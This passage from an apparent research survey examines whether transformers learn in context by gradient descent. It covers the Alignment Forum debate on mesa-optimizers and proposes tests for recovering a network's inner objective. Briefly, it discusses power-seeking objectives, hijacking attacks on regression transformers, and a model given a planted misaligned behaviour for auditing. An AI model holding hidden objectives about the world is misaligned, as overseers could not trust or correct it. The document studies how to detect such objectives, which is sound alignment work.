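Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, examined the other two measures and found a flaw in the one for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output vector to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. As a result, the original vector no longer cancels out, and the remainder makes the two changes look alike. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two unrelated random changes, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as the original output, would have a similarity of 1/4, which is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

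Deutch and colleagues also applied the measures to transformers with random weights. These networks cannot learn from a prompt, so a learned optimizer cannot explain any similarity they show. For the attention outputs, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets, and the untrained one between 0.04 and 0.18. For the changes in attention weights, the trained model scored 0.31 on one dataset and the untrained one 0.05, but their scores were nearly the same on two others. The first measure supports Deutch and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models match trained ones, but the conclusion is somewhat too strong for the second.

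They also give a structural reason to doubt the claim. In a forward pass, a layer can use only information from the layers below it. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, also brings information down from the layers above. A forward pass therefore could not easily imitate ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

Deutch and colleagues tested a variant of gradient descent that respects this limit. It reads a next-token prediction from every layer and updates each layer using the error in that layer's prediction. The average similarity rose but remained low, going from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention weights.

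This criticism does not apply to the regression networks. Their activations represent a small linear model, and the forward pass can compute that model's gradient without information from higher layers. Deutch and colleagues note that the two lines of work use "gradient descent" to mean different things.

### Reordered examples and different outputs

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, make a similar distinction. Some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, and training on regression produces such weights, but neither fact shows that training on natural text also produces them. The paper tests whether it does, mainly on LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

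Shen and colleagues tested whether order matters by rearranging eight examples in a language model's prompt. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but the model's predictions changed. The model's predictions changed considerably more than those of models fine-tuned one example at a time.

This rules out exact gradient descent on a loss that treats all examples alike, but not every inner loss. For example, a layer with forgetting can exactly minimize a squared-error loss that depends on the order of the examples. Suppose the keys and values are the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, the penalty is 1, and the query token's own key and value are left out. Without forgetting, ridge regression predicts 5 in either order. If each new pair halves the weight of the one before, the prediction is 4.91 in this order and 4.5 in the reverse order.

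Shen and colleagues also compared the construction's weights with LLaMa's. Scaled up to the size of LLaMa, the key and query matrices in the construction for one linear layer would be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMa's matrices have far fewer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because rotating a network's internal vectors and adjusting its weights to match can fill in the zeros without changing the computation. The comparison shows only that LLaMa does not contain the construction in its simplest coordinates.

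Comparing outputs is a more direct test. Shen and colleagues looked at the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same examples. The predictions from two prompts with the examples in different orders were more similar to each other than to those of a fine-tuned model. The same was true when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, as a stand-in for a small model inside the large one. That stand-in is doubtful because the regression networks hold their fitted rule in the activations, whereas fine-tuning changes the large model's weights. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning, but only weak evidence against a learned optimizer like those in the regression networks.

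### Recognizing a task

The model may not need to fit the examples if it already learned the task in training. Shen and colleagues suggest this explanation because fine-tuning needed many more examples than prompting. With 8 examples, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy on news topics and 49% on film reviews. With 512, it reached 69% and 75%, comparable to prompting with a few examples. The model had been trained on many news stories and reviews, so a short prompt may only have to indicate which existing ability to use.

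*When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) reviews further evidence for this view. On classification and multiple-choice tasks, replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones often lowers accuracy only modestly. A procedure that learned the task by fitting those labels would fail, so the examples must help in some other way, for instance by showing which labels are possible and how to format the answer.

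In the regression experiments, only the labels carry information about the rule. In a prompt about film reviews, the text of the reviews is almost enough to identify the task. Results about fitting labels in regression may therefore be weak evidence about how language models learn from such prompts.

Recognizing a task and fitting one can overlap, though. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on a small set of rules also recognized tasks, in the sense that they behaved like the known-task average. This predictor uses the squared error on the context to set the weight of each stored rule, so a description of it still contains a loss. A language model could similarly weight known tasks by how well they fit the prompt. The evidence on random labels counts against a different possibility, that the model starts with no information about the task and learns it from the labels.

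### Context as a change to the weights

More recently, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) avoided the linear approximation in *Learning without training*. They considered an attention layer followed by a feedforward network, and asked how the feedforward weights would have to change to give the same output without the examples.

Let $a$ be the attention output at the query without the examples, $a_C$ the output with them, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. The new matrix has to turn $a$ into $Wa_C$. The smallest change that achieves this is

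$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

and multiplying by $a$ confirms it, since $(W+\Delta W)a=Wa+W(a_C-a)=Wa_C$. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. For a simplified block, this is the whole proof. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the real context and with the changed weights differed by only about one part in a million.

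Later papers extend the result to more realistic architectures. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every position in the sequence, later blocks and layer normalization, adding a change to a bias vector, and tests the formula on small regression transformers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact equivalence for a block modelled on Google's Gemma language models, as long as certain internal activations are not zero.

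The equivalence between adding context and changing a weight is too general to show that the model optimizes anything. Suppose the attention output is a single number, 2 without the examples and 3 with them, and the feedforward weight is 4. The examples raise the product from 8 to 12, and a weight of 6 would also give 12 without them. Any context that changes the attention output corresponds to some such weight, even if the context is nonsense or the network is untrained. The model also never computes the new weight, as Dherin and colleagues stress.

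They also describe the weight changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but point out that any sequence of changes can be described this way. If the weight goes from 4 to 6 and then to 5, the first change is a gradient descent step of size 1 on the loss $-2W$, and the second is a step of the same size on the loss $W$. Neither loss has a minimum, and we can write them down only after seeing the changes. A loss counts as an inner objective only if we can specify it independently of the steps it is meant to explain.

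Dherin and colleagues do recover a real objective in the special case of linear attention with suitably chosen weights. The total change then equals one gradient step on the least-squares loss of the examples, which is the familiar one-layer construction in another form. For trained softmax transformers, they compared the implied changes with those from ordinary fine-tuning of the feedforward weights on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced the error similarly and pointed in similar directions. This comparison is better evidence of learning than the theorem, but it again comes from networks trained on linear regression.

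The implied change also depends on the query. In the example above, a second query might have attention outputs of 5 without the examples and 6 with them, and the equivalent weight would then be 4.8 instead of 6. A model that had fitted a rule to the examples should be able to apply that rule to every query. Dherin and colleagues therefore fitted a single change to as many as 100 queries at once. In a one-layer regression transformer, this change also worked well on new queries. The same test on a language model would be more informative than the exact equivalence, because the test could fail.

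### Compact representations of a task

Todd and colleagues, as summarized by Rød and colleagues, found that a small number of attention heads in language models carry compact representations, called function vectors, of the task that a prompt demonstrates. Yin and Steinhardt later compared these heads with induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current text and copy what followed it. They found that in larger models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. Induction heads may be a precursor that appears earlier in training.

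Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, measured how compact such a representation can be. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples all showed the same relation between facts, and corrupted versions whose examples were inconsistent. They then copied part of the model's 4,096-dimensional internal state from runs on the consistent prompts into runs on the corrupted ones. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, whereas copying all the remaining dimensions restored none.

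Controls support the idea that this subspace carries the task. Random subspaces of the same size and subspaces from other tasks had little effect. When Tang and colleagues inserted the state for a different relation, the model's answers shifted toward that relation. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and in a cross-language task. This evidence is causal, unlike the similarity scores and most of the probe results.

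A compact task representation is compatible with both recognition and optimization. A least-squares fit also produces one, the fitted rule $w$. In a linear attention layer, replacing the compressed matrix with one from another context would likewise redirect the predictions. The experiments of Tang and colleagues show where a model keeps the result of reading the examples, but they don't show how it arrived at that result. Their theory models in-context learning as ridge regression on a few relevant dimensions, and they say explicitly that it doesn't prove how a transformer implements the process.

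The model probably learned the relations in these prompts during training, so it could have retrieved a stored representation rather than learned from the examples. Tasks that are new to the model would distinguish these explanations better.

### Numerical functions and scored examples

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave language models regression tasks as text. They drew random functions of one to four variables and showed the models up to 49 noisy input-output pairs from each. They mainly tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and used Llama, Gemma-3 and Mistral models for comparison.

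They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A kernel determines how smooth the functions are. If $K$ contains the kernel values between the example inputs and $k_\star$ those between the examples and the query, the best prediction is

$$k_\star^\top\,(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\,y .$$

This is ridge regression on the kernel's features, so the experiment compares language models against a known inner loss, much as the early studies did with regression transformers.

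The models' errors fell as the number of examples grew, and were generally close to those of the best predictor. The errors stayed well below those expected from copying the nearest example's label. The functions were new, so the models could not have achieved this accuracy by recognizing a familiar function, though they may well have recognized the general kind of problem. However, many procedures could produce errors this small. The result makes it plausible that language models fit something like a smooth function to the numbers, but it doesn't show whether they reduce a loss or, if they do, which one.

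Akata and colleagues also tried to infer which functions the models' predictions are biased toward, by finding the kernel under which those predictions were most probable. This was a kernel for very rough functions. But the same test also selected the rough kernel for predictors with a known smooth kernel, because rough kernels allow a wider range of predictions. After a correction for this, smoother kernels scored best in some cases, although the models still seemed biased toward functions that vary over short distances. Further training on smooth functions shifted the models' predictions toward smoother kernels, so the models' bias is not fixed.

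Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, consider prompts in which each example answer has a score. They construct attention weights that combine the examples in proportion to their scores, much as the REINFORCE algorithm does when it trains a model to earn more reward. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. They also find that several language models attend more to examples with higher scores and shift their outputs toward them. A model that had learned from text to imitate highly rated answers would show both effects, so the experiments don't establish that the models compute a gradient of expected reward.

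## Whether these networks count as optimizers

Readers began debating whether a gradient step makes a network a mesa-optimizer as soon as von Oswald and colleagues released the first version of their regression paper in 2022. A user called LawrenceC summarized the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and commenters disagreed about what an optimizer is.

David Dalrymple (davidad) considered the paper strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice and thought readers of the summary could miss this. LawrenceC defended that reading by quoting Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition of an optimizer requires a search and an explicitly represented objective. On this view, the network qualifies because it uses gradient descent, an optimization algorithm, to minimize squared error, an objective.

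A user called nostalgebraist replied that nothing in the network represents the objective. Unlike a program that can differentiate any function it is given, the regression network computes only one fixed function, which happens to be the derivative of squared error, so nobody could redirect it to absolute error. If that made the network an optimizer, nostalgebraist argued, every program would be one, because we can always invent a function that the program's behavior maximizes. Nostalgebraist still accepted that the network implements "gradient descent on squared error", as long as nobody takes this to mean a general procedure applied to squared error. LawrenceC found it sensible to define an optimizer as a search process that can be retargeted, and added the objection to the summary.

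Another commenter granted that the network optimizes something but saw little danger in it. They thought worrying behaviour, such as seeking power, comes from objectives defined over outcomes in the world, and that most functions are safe to optimize.

### What the layer represents

The one-layer network holds the labels and, after the update, the remaining error on each example, but it never computes its loss, the sum of squared errors. It also never compares two rules to see which fits better. This alone doesn't disqualify it as an optimizer, because gradient descent needs only the gradient, and a training program can run without evaluating the loss. Hubinger and colleagues count such learning algorithms as optimizers.

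Nostalgebraist is right that replaceability separates the layer from modern training software. In that software, a programmer can rewrite the line that defines the loss, and the software derives the new gradient. The layer contains only the finished formula. But a program is also a fixed function if its programmer works out the gradient of squared error by hand and codes only the result, and most people would still say that it fits a model by gradient descent. Strictly requiring a replaceable loss would exclude this program too.

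The objection that everything would count as an optimizer is weaker. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and they avoid this triviality by defining optimization by internal structure. Squared error also led to specific weights, which von Oswald and colleagues found in the trained layer, and it correctly predicted what happens when the layer runs repeatedly, so it was not invented to fit whatever the network did.

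The repetition matters because a single step from zero does not single out squared error. The loss

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,w^\top x_i$$

has the same gradient at $w=0$, although it has no minimum. Gradient descent on this loss would take the same step every time, whereas the repeated layer takes smaller steps as the remaining errors shrink. The claim that the network reduces squared error is therefore better supported when the layer runs several times than when it runs once.

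Hubinger and colleagues' definition of mesa-optimization also excludes meta-optimization, in which the task itself is to optimize. It covers only networks that optimize because doing so helps with some other task. This condition is harder to apply to the regression networks, which are a borderline case. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that training a model to learn in context can be seen as a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. But the training loss rewards only a correct prediction for the query, however the network arrives at it. The transformers trained to predict dynamical systems are a clearer case of mesa-optimization, since their training sequences contained no labelled examples.

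### Editing the weights

We can test how far the objective can be changed by writing down everything that a single linear attention layer can compute. With the query's label slot starting at zero and the final change of sign included, its prediction always has the form

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^n (c\,y_i + b^\top x_i)\,(x_i^\top M x_\star + y_i\, m^\top x_\star),$$

where the number $c$, the vectors $b$ and $m$ and the matrix $M$ come from the layer's weights. The plain gradient step has $c=\eta/n$, $M=I$, and zeros for $b$ and $m$.

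Reversing the sign of $c$ makes the layer increase the loss. In the running example, with context (1, 2), (2, 4), query 3 and step size 1/3, the new weight is −5/3 instead of 5/3. The loss rises from 5 to 16.8, and the layer predicts −5. A single step from zero can also be described as lowering squared error on the reversed labels −2 and −4. Running the edited layer again distinguishes the two descriptions, because the weight moves further from every good fit, while descent on the reversed labels would converge to a weight of −2.

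Changing $b$ gives the layer different targets. With $b = c\beta$, it takes a gradient step toward the labels $y_i + \beta^\top x_i$. If $\beta = 1$, the labels in the example become 3 and 6, and the new weight is 2.5. The squared error on these labels falls from 11.25 to 0.31. Changing $M$ alters the length of the step in each direction and can make the layer ignore an input coordinate.

None of these edits can turn squared error into absolute error. For the average absolute error, one step from zero gives the weight

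$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{sign}(y_i)\,x_i ,$$

which depends on the signs of the labels but not their sizes. In the example the weight would be 0.5, and it would stay 0.5 if both labels were ten times as large.

No weights achieve this. When a context has one example and only its label $y$ varies, with the input and query fixed, the layer's prediction is a polynomial in $y$ of degree at most two. The absolute-error step gives a prediction that is constant for all positive labels and has the opposite sign for negative ones. But a polynomial that is constant for all positive $y$ is constant everywhere, so it cannot change sign. Adding linear attention layers only raises the polynomial's degree, so a deeper network could approximate the step over a limited range of labels but never compute it exactly.

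Nostalgebraist was therefore right about absolute error. The limit is stricter than the forum argument required, because the layer can't switch to absolute error even if we choose every weight. Someone with access to the weights can still change other aspects of the objective by choosing the direction of optimization and, within limits, the targets.

### A loss that depends on the prompt

LawrenceC then asked whether a hypothetical transformer that switches between several losses depending on its prompt would count as an optimizer. If no prompt could switch the loss but changing a parameter inside the network could, LawrenceC also asked how much of the circuit one could change before it became a new circuit. LawrenceC suspected that there might be no clear cutoff.

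Such a network is possible with a different kind of attention. Bai and colleagues replace the softmax with ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose a token holds the current rule $w$ and a positive number $\delta$, and let $r_i = w^\top x_i - y_i$ be the error on example $i$. Three attention heads can compute

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(r_i+\delta) - \operatorname{ReLU}(r_i-\delta) - \operatorname{ReLU}(\delta),$$

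which equals $r_i$ when the error is between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, and stays at the nearer limit otherwise. Multiplying by $x_i$ and averaging over the examples gives the gradient of the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and grows in a straight line for large ones.

In the running example, the errors at $w=0$ are −2 and −4. With $\delta=10$, the heads leave them unchanged, and the step gives a weight of 5/3, the same as with squared error. With $\delta=1$, the heads change both errors to −1, and the step gives a weight of 0.5, the same as with absolute error. If $\delta$ comes from the prompt, the prompt determines the loss. However, this network is constructed by hand, and training may not produce it. It also covers only one family of losses. Bai and colleagues prove that similar transformers can approximate gradient descent on a broad class of smooth convex losses, but each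 construction is built for a particular loss. None computes the gradient from a description of an arbitrary loss, so even the adjustable network would not fully meet nostalgebraist's requirement.

Bai and colleagues also study in-context algorithm selection, in which one transformer uses different methods on different inputs. In one construction, the network tests the context, for example by checking whether every label is 0 or 1, then runs logistic regression if the data is for classification and linear regression otherwise. In another, it fits several candidates to part of the context and uses the one that does best on the remaining examples.

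Suppose the candidates are ridge regression with penalties 0 and 1. Fitted to the example (1, 2), they give the weights 2 and 1. The fit without a penalty scores better if the held-out example is (2, 4), and the fit with the penalty scores better if it is (2, 2). This network computes a score for each candidate and compares the scores, so it matches the wording of Hubinger and colleagues more closely than the one-layer network does.

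In experiments, trained transformers can adapt in this way too. One was trained on regression tasks with two noise levels, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. It came close to the best possible predictor on both, and after about 20 examples it did better than ridge regression with any single penalty. Transformers trained on only one noise level did well on that level and worse on the other. Bai and colleagues also report a single transformer that handled both regression and classification.

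These results do not quite provide the network LawrenceC described. They concern prediction accuracy, so the trained transformers might not contain the constructed switches. A Bayesian predictor that averages over both noise levels would also behave like ridge regression with one penalty or the other once the noise level is clear, without choosing between algorithms. The transformers also receive no separate instruction that sets the loss. The loss depends on the examples, so the same examples always lead to the same loss, and we could describe the whole procedure as one larger objective with the switch built in.

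Later work on selection keeps the objective even more clearly fixed. In *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), a transformer must identify which earlier position in a sequence determines the next token. A three-layer construction compares the probability of the observed tokens under each candidate position, in a way that resembles Bayesian averaging. The network always uses this probability to choose between the candidates.

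Nostalgebraist argued that if language models work out from the prompt what to optimize, a network with a fixed loss cannot explain how they do it. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a sceptical forum post about the 2022 paper, raises the same problem of how a language model would determine its loss. Algorithm selection is a partial answer for cases where the form of the data reveals which loss is suitable.

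### Solving without steps

Some networks may not take steps at all, such as the one constructed in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, which approximates the least-squares formula directly. Under a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues, a network like this is not an optimizer, because it runs no search. It would be strange, though, to exclude a network that minimizes the loss almost exactly and include one that takes a single short step toward the minimum. That single step is also just a formula, a constant times $X^\top y$. For least squares, one step of Newton's method from any starting rule $w_0$ even gives the closed-form solution:

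$$w_0 - (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top(Xw_0 - y) = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

When a network iterates over several layers, a later layer can correct an error introduced halfway through the computation, whereas a formula evaluated in one step has no later step to do this. An experimenter could measure the correction by changing the activations between layers. Take two identical layers in the running example, where the right prediction is 6. After the first layer, the weight is 5/3. Suppose the experimenter then changes the activations of all tokens to those for a weight of 1, which predicts 3. The second layer raises the weight to 11/6 and the prediction to 5.5, correcting most of the error.

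Even the iterative network corrects only errors in its fit to the context, not errors in its prediction for the query. If someone changes just the query's label slot, so that the prediction after the first layer is 4 instead of 5, the second layer still adds 0.83. The result is 4.83 instead of 5.83, and further layers would never remove the difference.

All of these networks count as optimizers if the computation only has to reduce a known loss. If it has to involve search, networks that refine a rule over several layers are better candidates than the one-step layer and the direct solver, which belong together.

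### Objectives about the world

The regression network's inner loss depends only on a rule and on numbers already in the context. If a company used the layer to forecast a price and the forecast moved the price, the layer would still give the same forecast, because nothing in it represents what happens after the output. The commenter who denied the danger was therefore right about this network.

LawrenceC objected that gradient descent, which trains neural networks, would not be an optimizer if only power-seeking systems counted. The commenter accepted that these systems optimize, but said the concern about mesa-optimizers is mostly about objectives that involve consequences. This is compatible with the view of Hubinger and colleagues, who are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world. They assume that search is enough to expect a coherent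 objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

Search may not be necessary for a network to have a harmful objective. In a simple game where an agent opens chests with keys, a small feedforward network can learn to head for the nearest key. It does no explicit search, but it behaves as if it valued keys for their own sake. So knowing whether a network is an optimizer would not be enough to know whether it is safe.

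LawrenceC's broad use of "mesa-optimizer" suits claims about what training can produce, and it includes the regression networks. Nostalgebraist's use is better for claims about a general search procedure that researchers might find in a network and redirect toward a new goal. The one-layer network is not evidence that such procedures exist. For claims about danger, the word needs a qualifier such as "consequentialist", which applies to none of the regression networks.

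The broad use still matters for safety arguments. Another reply in the thread pointed out that the result weakens the argument that learned optimization is too inefficient for training to favour it. The result does not affect the argument that training would favour objectives about fitting data over objectives about the world. The same reply predicted that researchers would find consequentialist mesa-optimizers in Decision Transformers, which are trained to choose actions that achieve a requested reward.

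## Using these networks to test methods that recover objectives

The regression networks could be used to test methods that recover objectives, whether or not the networks count as optimizers. The table shows how researchers know the inner objective in each case so far.

| Network | Evidence for the objective | How exactly it is known | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear attention layer, regression | Proofs and trained weights | Squared error, with a step size or preconditioner that can be read from the weights | Whether a single step singles out squared error |
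| Looped linear layer | Trained weights and outputs | Squared error, reduced by GD++ | Whether GD++ was fitted after the fact |
| Five separate linear layers | Outputs; the weight comparison failed for most seeds | Squared error, with approximate steps | The exact update in each layer |
| One linear layer, next-state prediction | Trained weights, and a proof for some starting tokens | Squared error on past transitions | A faint second pattern in the weights |
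| Deep transformers, next-state prediction | Probes and error curves | Roughly least squares on learned features | Whether later layers use what the probes find |
| Deep softmax transformers, regression | Outputs and probes | Least squares or ridge regression on ordinary contexts | The algorithm, and the objective on unusual contexts |
| Softmax transformers trained on few rules | Outputs only | Close to the known-task average | How the network computes it |
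| Softmax layer trained by a gradient-descent teacher | Proof | Exponential classification loss | Whether labels alone would lead to it |
| Mesa-layers in language models | Design | The form of each layer's loss | What these losses reveal about the whole model |
| Ordinary language models | None that identifies a loss | Not known | Whether there is an inner loss at all |

A test should start with the networks whose objective is known from proofs or from their weights. The objective of a deep softmax transformer is inferred from its behaviour, so if a method gives a surprising result there, either the method or the behavioural description could be wrong.

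### Related tests on other networks

No published study appears to have tested an objective-recovery method on a transformer that learns regression in context. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called for more rigorous and general ways to distinguish mesa-optimization from other forms of in-context learning. Such methods would determine whether a network optimizes, but they might not identify its objective.

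*IR$^3$* (2026) runs similar tests on language models trained from Llama-2-7B. It uses five existing reward models, which score answers, as the known rewards. It infers a reward from how training changed the language model's behaviour, then compares this with the reward model used in training. The known answer is the base objective, so if a model had acquired a different inner objective, a method that correctly identified it would score lower.

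In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. AI agents with access to these descriptions did better than baselines at investigating an intentionally misaligned model, but the researchers had planted a behaviour in that model rather than a known loss. The method also couldn't run on a regression transformer, because both copies start from the network under study and a regression transformer isn't trained to produce text.

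The closest work on regression networks is Anwar and colleagues' study of hijacking attacks. They used the attacks to compare transformers with gradient descent and least squares, but did not try to infer an objective.

### Varying one label

A behavioural test could start by changing one label and recording the prediction. Suppose a network takes one gradient step from zero on the average of $\rho(w^\top x_i - y_i)$, where $\rho$ is an unknown loss that treats positive and negative errors alike. Its prediction is

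$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \rho'(y_i)\,\langle x_i, x_\star\rangle .$$

If only $y_j$ varies, the prediction traces the slope $\rho'$ of the loss, up to a scale factor and a constant. Squared error gives a straight line, absolute error gives a jump at zero, and the Huber loss gives a line that flattens at both ends.

In the running example, with step size 1/3 and query 3, suppose the second label takes the values 1, 3, 4 and 19. The squared-error step predicts 2, 4, 5 and 20. A Huber step that limits errors to 3 predicts 2, 4, 4 and 4, and an absolute-error step predicts 1.5 every time. The squared-error and Huber predictions agree until the label exceeds 3, so an experimenter who tried only small changes to the label could not tell the two steps apart.

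If the network reaches the minimum, the response depends on the curvature of the loss at the remaining errors. The examples must then conflict, because a rule that fits them all perfectly minimizes all three losses. Suppose three examples have input 1 and labels 1, 1 and 4. Raising the last label to 10 moves the squared-error fit from 2 to 4, but the absolute-error fit stays at 1.

A prediction that is linear in the labels is good evidence for squared error, but it doesn't identify the number of steps, the preconditioner or the size of a ridge penalty. Any number of gradient steps from zero on squared error gives such a prediction, as long as the step sizes don't depend on the labels.

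A curved response is harder to interpret because the prior can also cause it. Suppose a network has learned the known-task average for the rules 1 and −1, with noise variance 0.25. For the single pair $(1, y)$ and the query 1, it predicts $\tanh(4y)$. Labels of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 give predictions of 0.38, 0.96 and 1.00. The curve flattens much as it would under a Huber loss, but the formula uses squared errors, and the flattening occurs because there are only two possible rules. Longer contexts distinguish the two explanations. If every example is (1, 0.5), a Huber fit approaches 0.5 as the context grows, whereas the known-task average approaches 1.

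Networks trained on varying noise levels pose a similar problem. They use the labels to set the ridge penalty, so their predictions can change nonlinearly with a label even though the loss is squared error for every penalty.

### Measuring the ridge penalty

An experimenter can estimate a ridge penalty from how much it shrinks a known rule. With one-dimensional inputs, let $s = \sum_i x_i^2$. If the labels follow a rule exactly, ridge regression recovers the fraction $f = s/(s+\lambda)$ of its weight, so

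$$\lambda = \frac{s\,(1-f)}{f}.$$

On the context (1, 2), (2, 4), the true weight is 2 and $s$ is 5. If a network arrives at the weight 5/3, which is 5/6 of the true weight, this implies a penalty of 1. But one gradient step of size 1/3 on plain squared error, which has no penalty, also gives 5/3. The two procedures make the same prediction for every query on this context. They also respond in the same way to changes in either label, because both predict $0.5\,y_1 + y_2$ for the query 3.

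They come apart when the inputs change. On the context (2, 2), (4, 4), the true weight is 1. The gradient step gives

$$\frac{1/3}{2}\,(2\cdot 2 + 4\cdot 4) = \frac{10}{3},$$

while ridge regression with penalty 1 gives $20/(20+1) = 20/21$. Applied to the gradient step, the formula for the penalty now returns −14, which makes no sense as a penalty and shows that the ridge description was wrong.

The next table repeats the estimate for three pairs of inputs. It includes two gradient steps of size 0.2367, which I chose to match the other procedures on the original context.

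| Procedure | Inputs 0.6 and 0.8 ($s=1$) | Inputs 1 and 2 ($s=5$) | Inputs 2 and 4 ($s=20$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 5 | 1 | −14 |
| Two gradient steps | 3.5 | 1 | −43 |
| Ridge regression with penalty 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only ridge regression gives a constant estimate.

 

One drawback of scaling the inputs is that deep softmax transformers predict badly on inputs far larger than those in training, whatever their objective. But ordinary contexts already contain a wide range of curvatures. With 40 standard Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, which play the role of $s$, typically run from about 4 to more than 100. An experimenter can estimate the network's implied rule from its predictions for many queries and measure the shrinkage along each eigenvector. The directions with the smallest eigenvalues provide the most information, because changing the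 penalty from 1 to 2 lowers the recovered fraction from 80% to 67% where the eigenvalue is 4, but only from 99% to 98% where it is 100.

If the network estimates the noise from its context, exact labels will lower its penalty. The experimenter would then have to repeat the measurement at several noise levels and average over many draws of the noise.

### Two objectives for the same step

Changing the inputs separates the gradient step from ridge regression, but another objective fits the gradient step on every context. Consider

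$$J(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,w^\top x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the average product of the predictions and the labels, a loose measure of their correlation, and the second subtracts a penalty on the size of $w$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, which is also the result of one gradient step on squared error from $w = 0$. The step therefore maximizes $J$, or equivalently minimizes $-J$.

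With step size 1/3, $J$ is $5w - 1.5w^2$ on the first context and $10w - 1.5w^2$ on the second. The maxima are at 5/3 and 10/3, the same weights as before. Because both objectives lead to the same formula, an experimenter cannot distinguish them by running the layer once per context, however many contexts they try, or by inspecting the layer's parameters.

Published descriptions of linear attention differ in this way. *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* (2025) and *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) derive its update from a loss that rewards correlation between predictions and values. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) obtains the same sum of value-key products from one gradient step on squared error, starting from a weight of zero. The two losses give different updates when the starting weight is not zero. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026)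 notes that replacing squared error with an inner product removes the residual, the part of the update that depends on the remaining error.

Repeating the update therefore provides a test. The table shows the weight on the original context after each step of size 1/3.

| Objective | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.67 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| Correlation without a penalty | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
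| Correlation minus the norm penalty | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

When von Oswald and colleagues ran their trained layer repeatedly, with damping, it followed gradient descent on squared error. This is strong evidence about the update rule but weaker evidence about the layer's objective in normal use, because training ran the layer once and scored only the query's label slot. Training therefore never rewarded the changes to the context labels that make repeated runs converge. For a single run, a fair test would have to accept either objective. In a looped network, training rewards using the remaining errors, so squared error is the better answer.

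The ambiguity would affect some recovery methods more than others. *Insights from the Inverse* describes maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward under which the observed behaviour does better than any alternative. On the original context, the weight that minimizes squared error is 2, not 5/3. A method that assumes optimal behaviour would therefore rule out squared error and could return $J$ instead. To recover squared error, it would have to allow for an optimizer that stops early.

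### Reading the weights and changing the activations

An experimenter with access to the weights can read the one-layer network's objective from the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$. Access to the weights also allows a simple check on any method that uses them. For any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $W_K$ with $RW_K$ and $W_Q$ with $(R^{-1})^\top W_Q$ changes both matrices but not the product $W_K^\top W_Q$, so one trained layer yields any number of layers with different weights and the same computation. A method that assigns these layers different objectives is responding to the arbitrary choice of $R$.

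For each head, the same two products also determine what a softmax layer computes, but the softmax makes it harder to read a loss from them. A linear layer can sometimes replace a softmax layer. In their work on dynamical systems, von Oswald and colleagues recorded the outputs of one softmax layer and trained a linear attention layer to reproduce them. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first this way barely affected the network's predictions. The replacement did not work for the first layer, which binds neighbouring observations. They replaced only one layer at a time, so it remains open whether someone could linearize all the later layers together and read a loss from the result.

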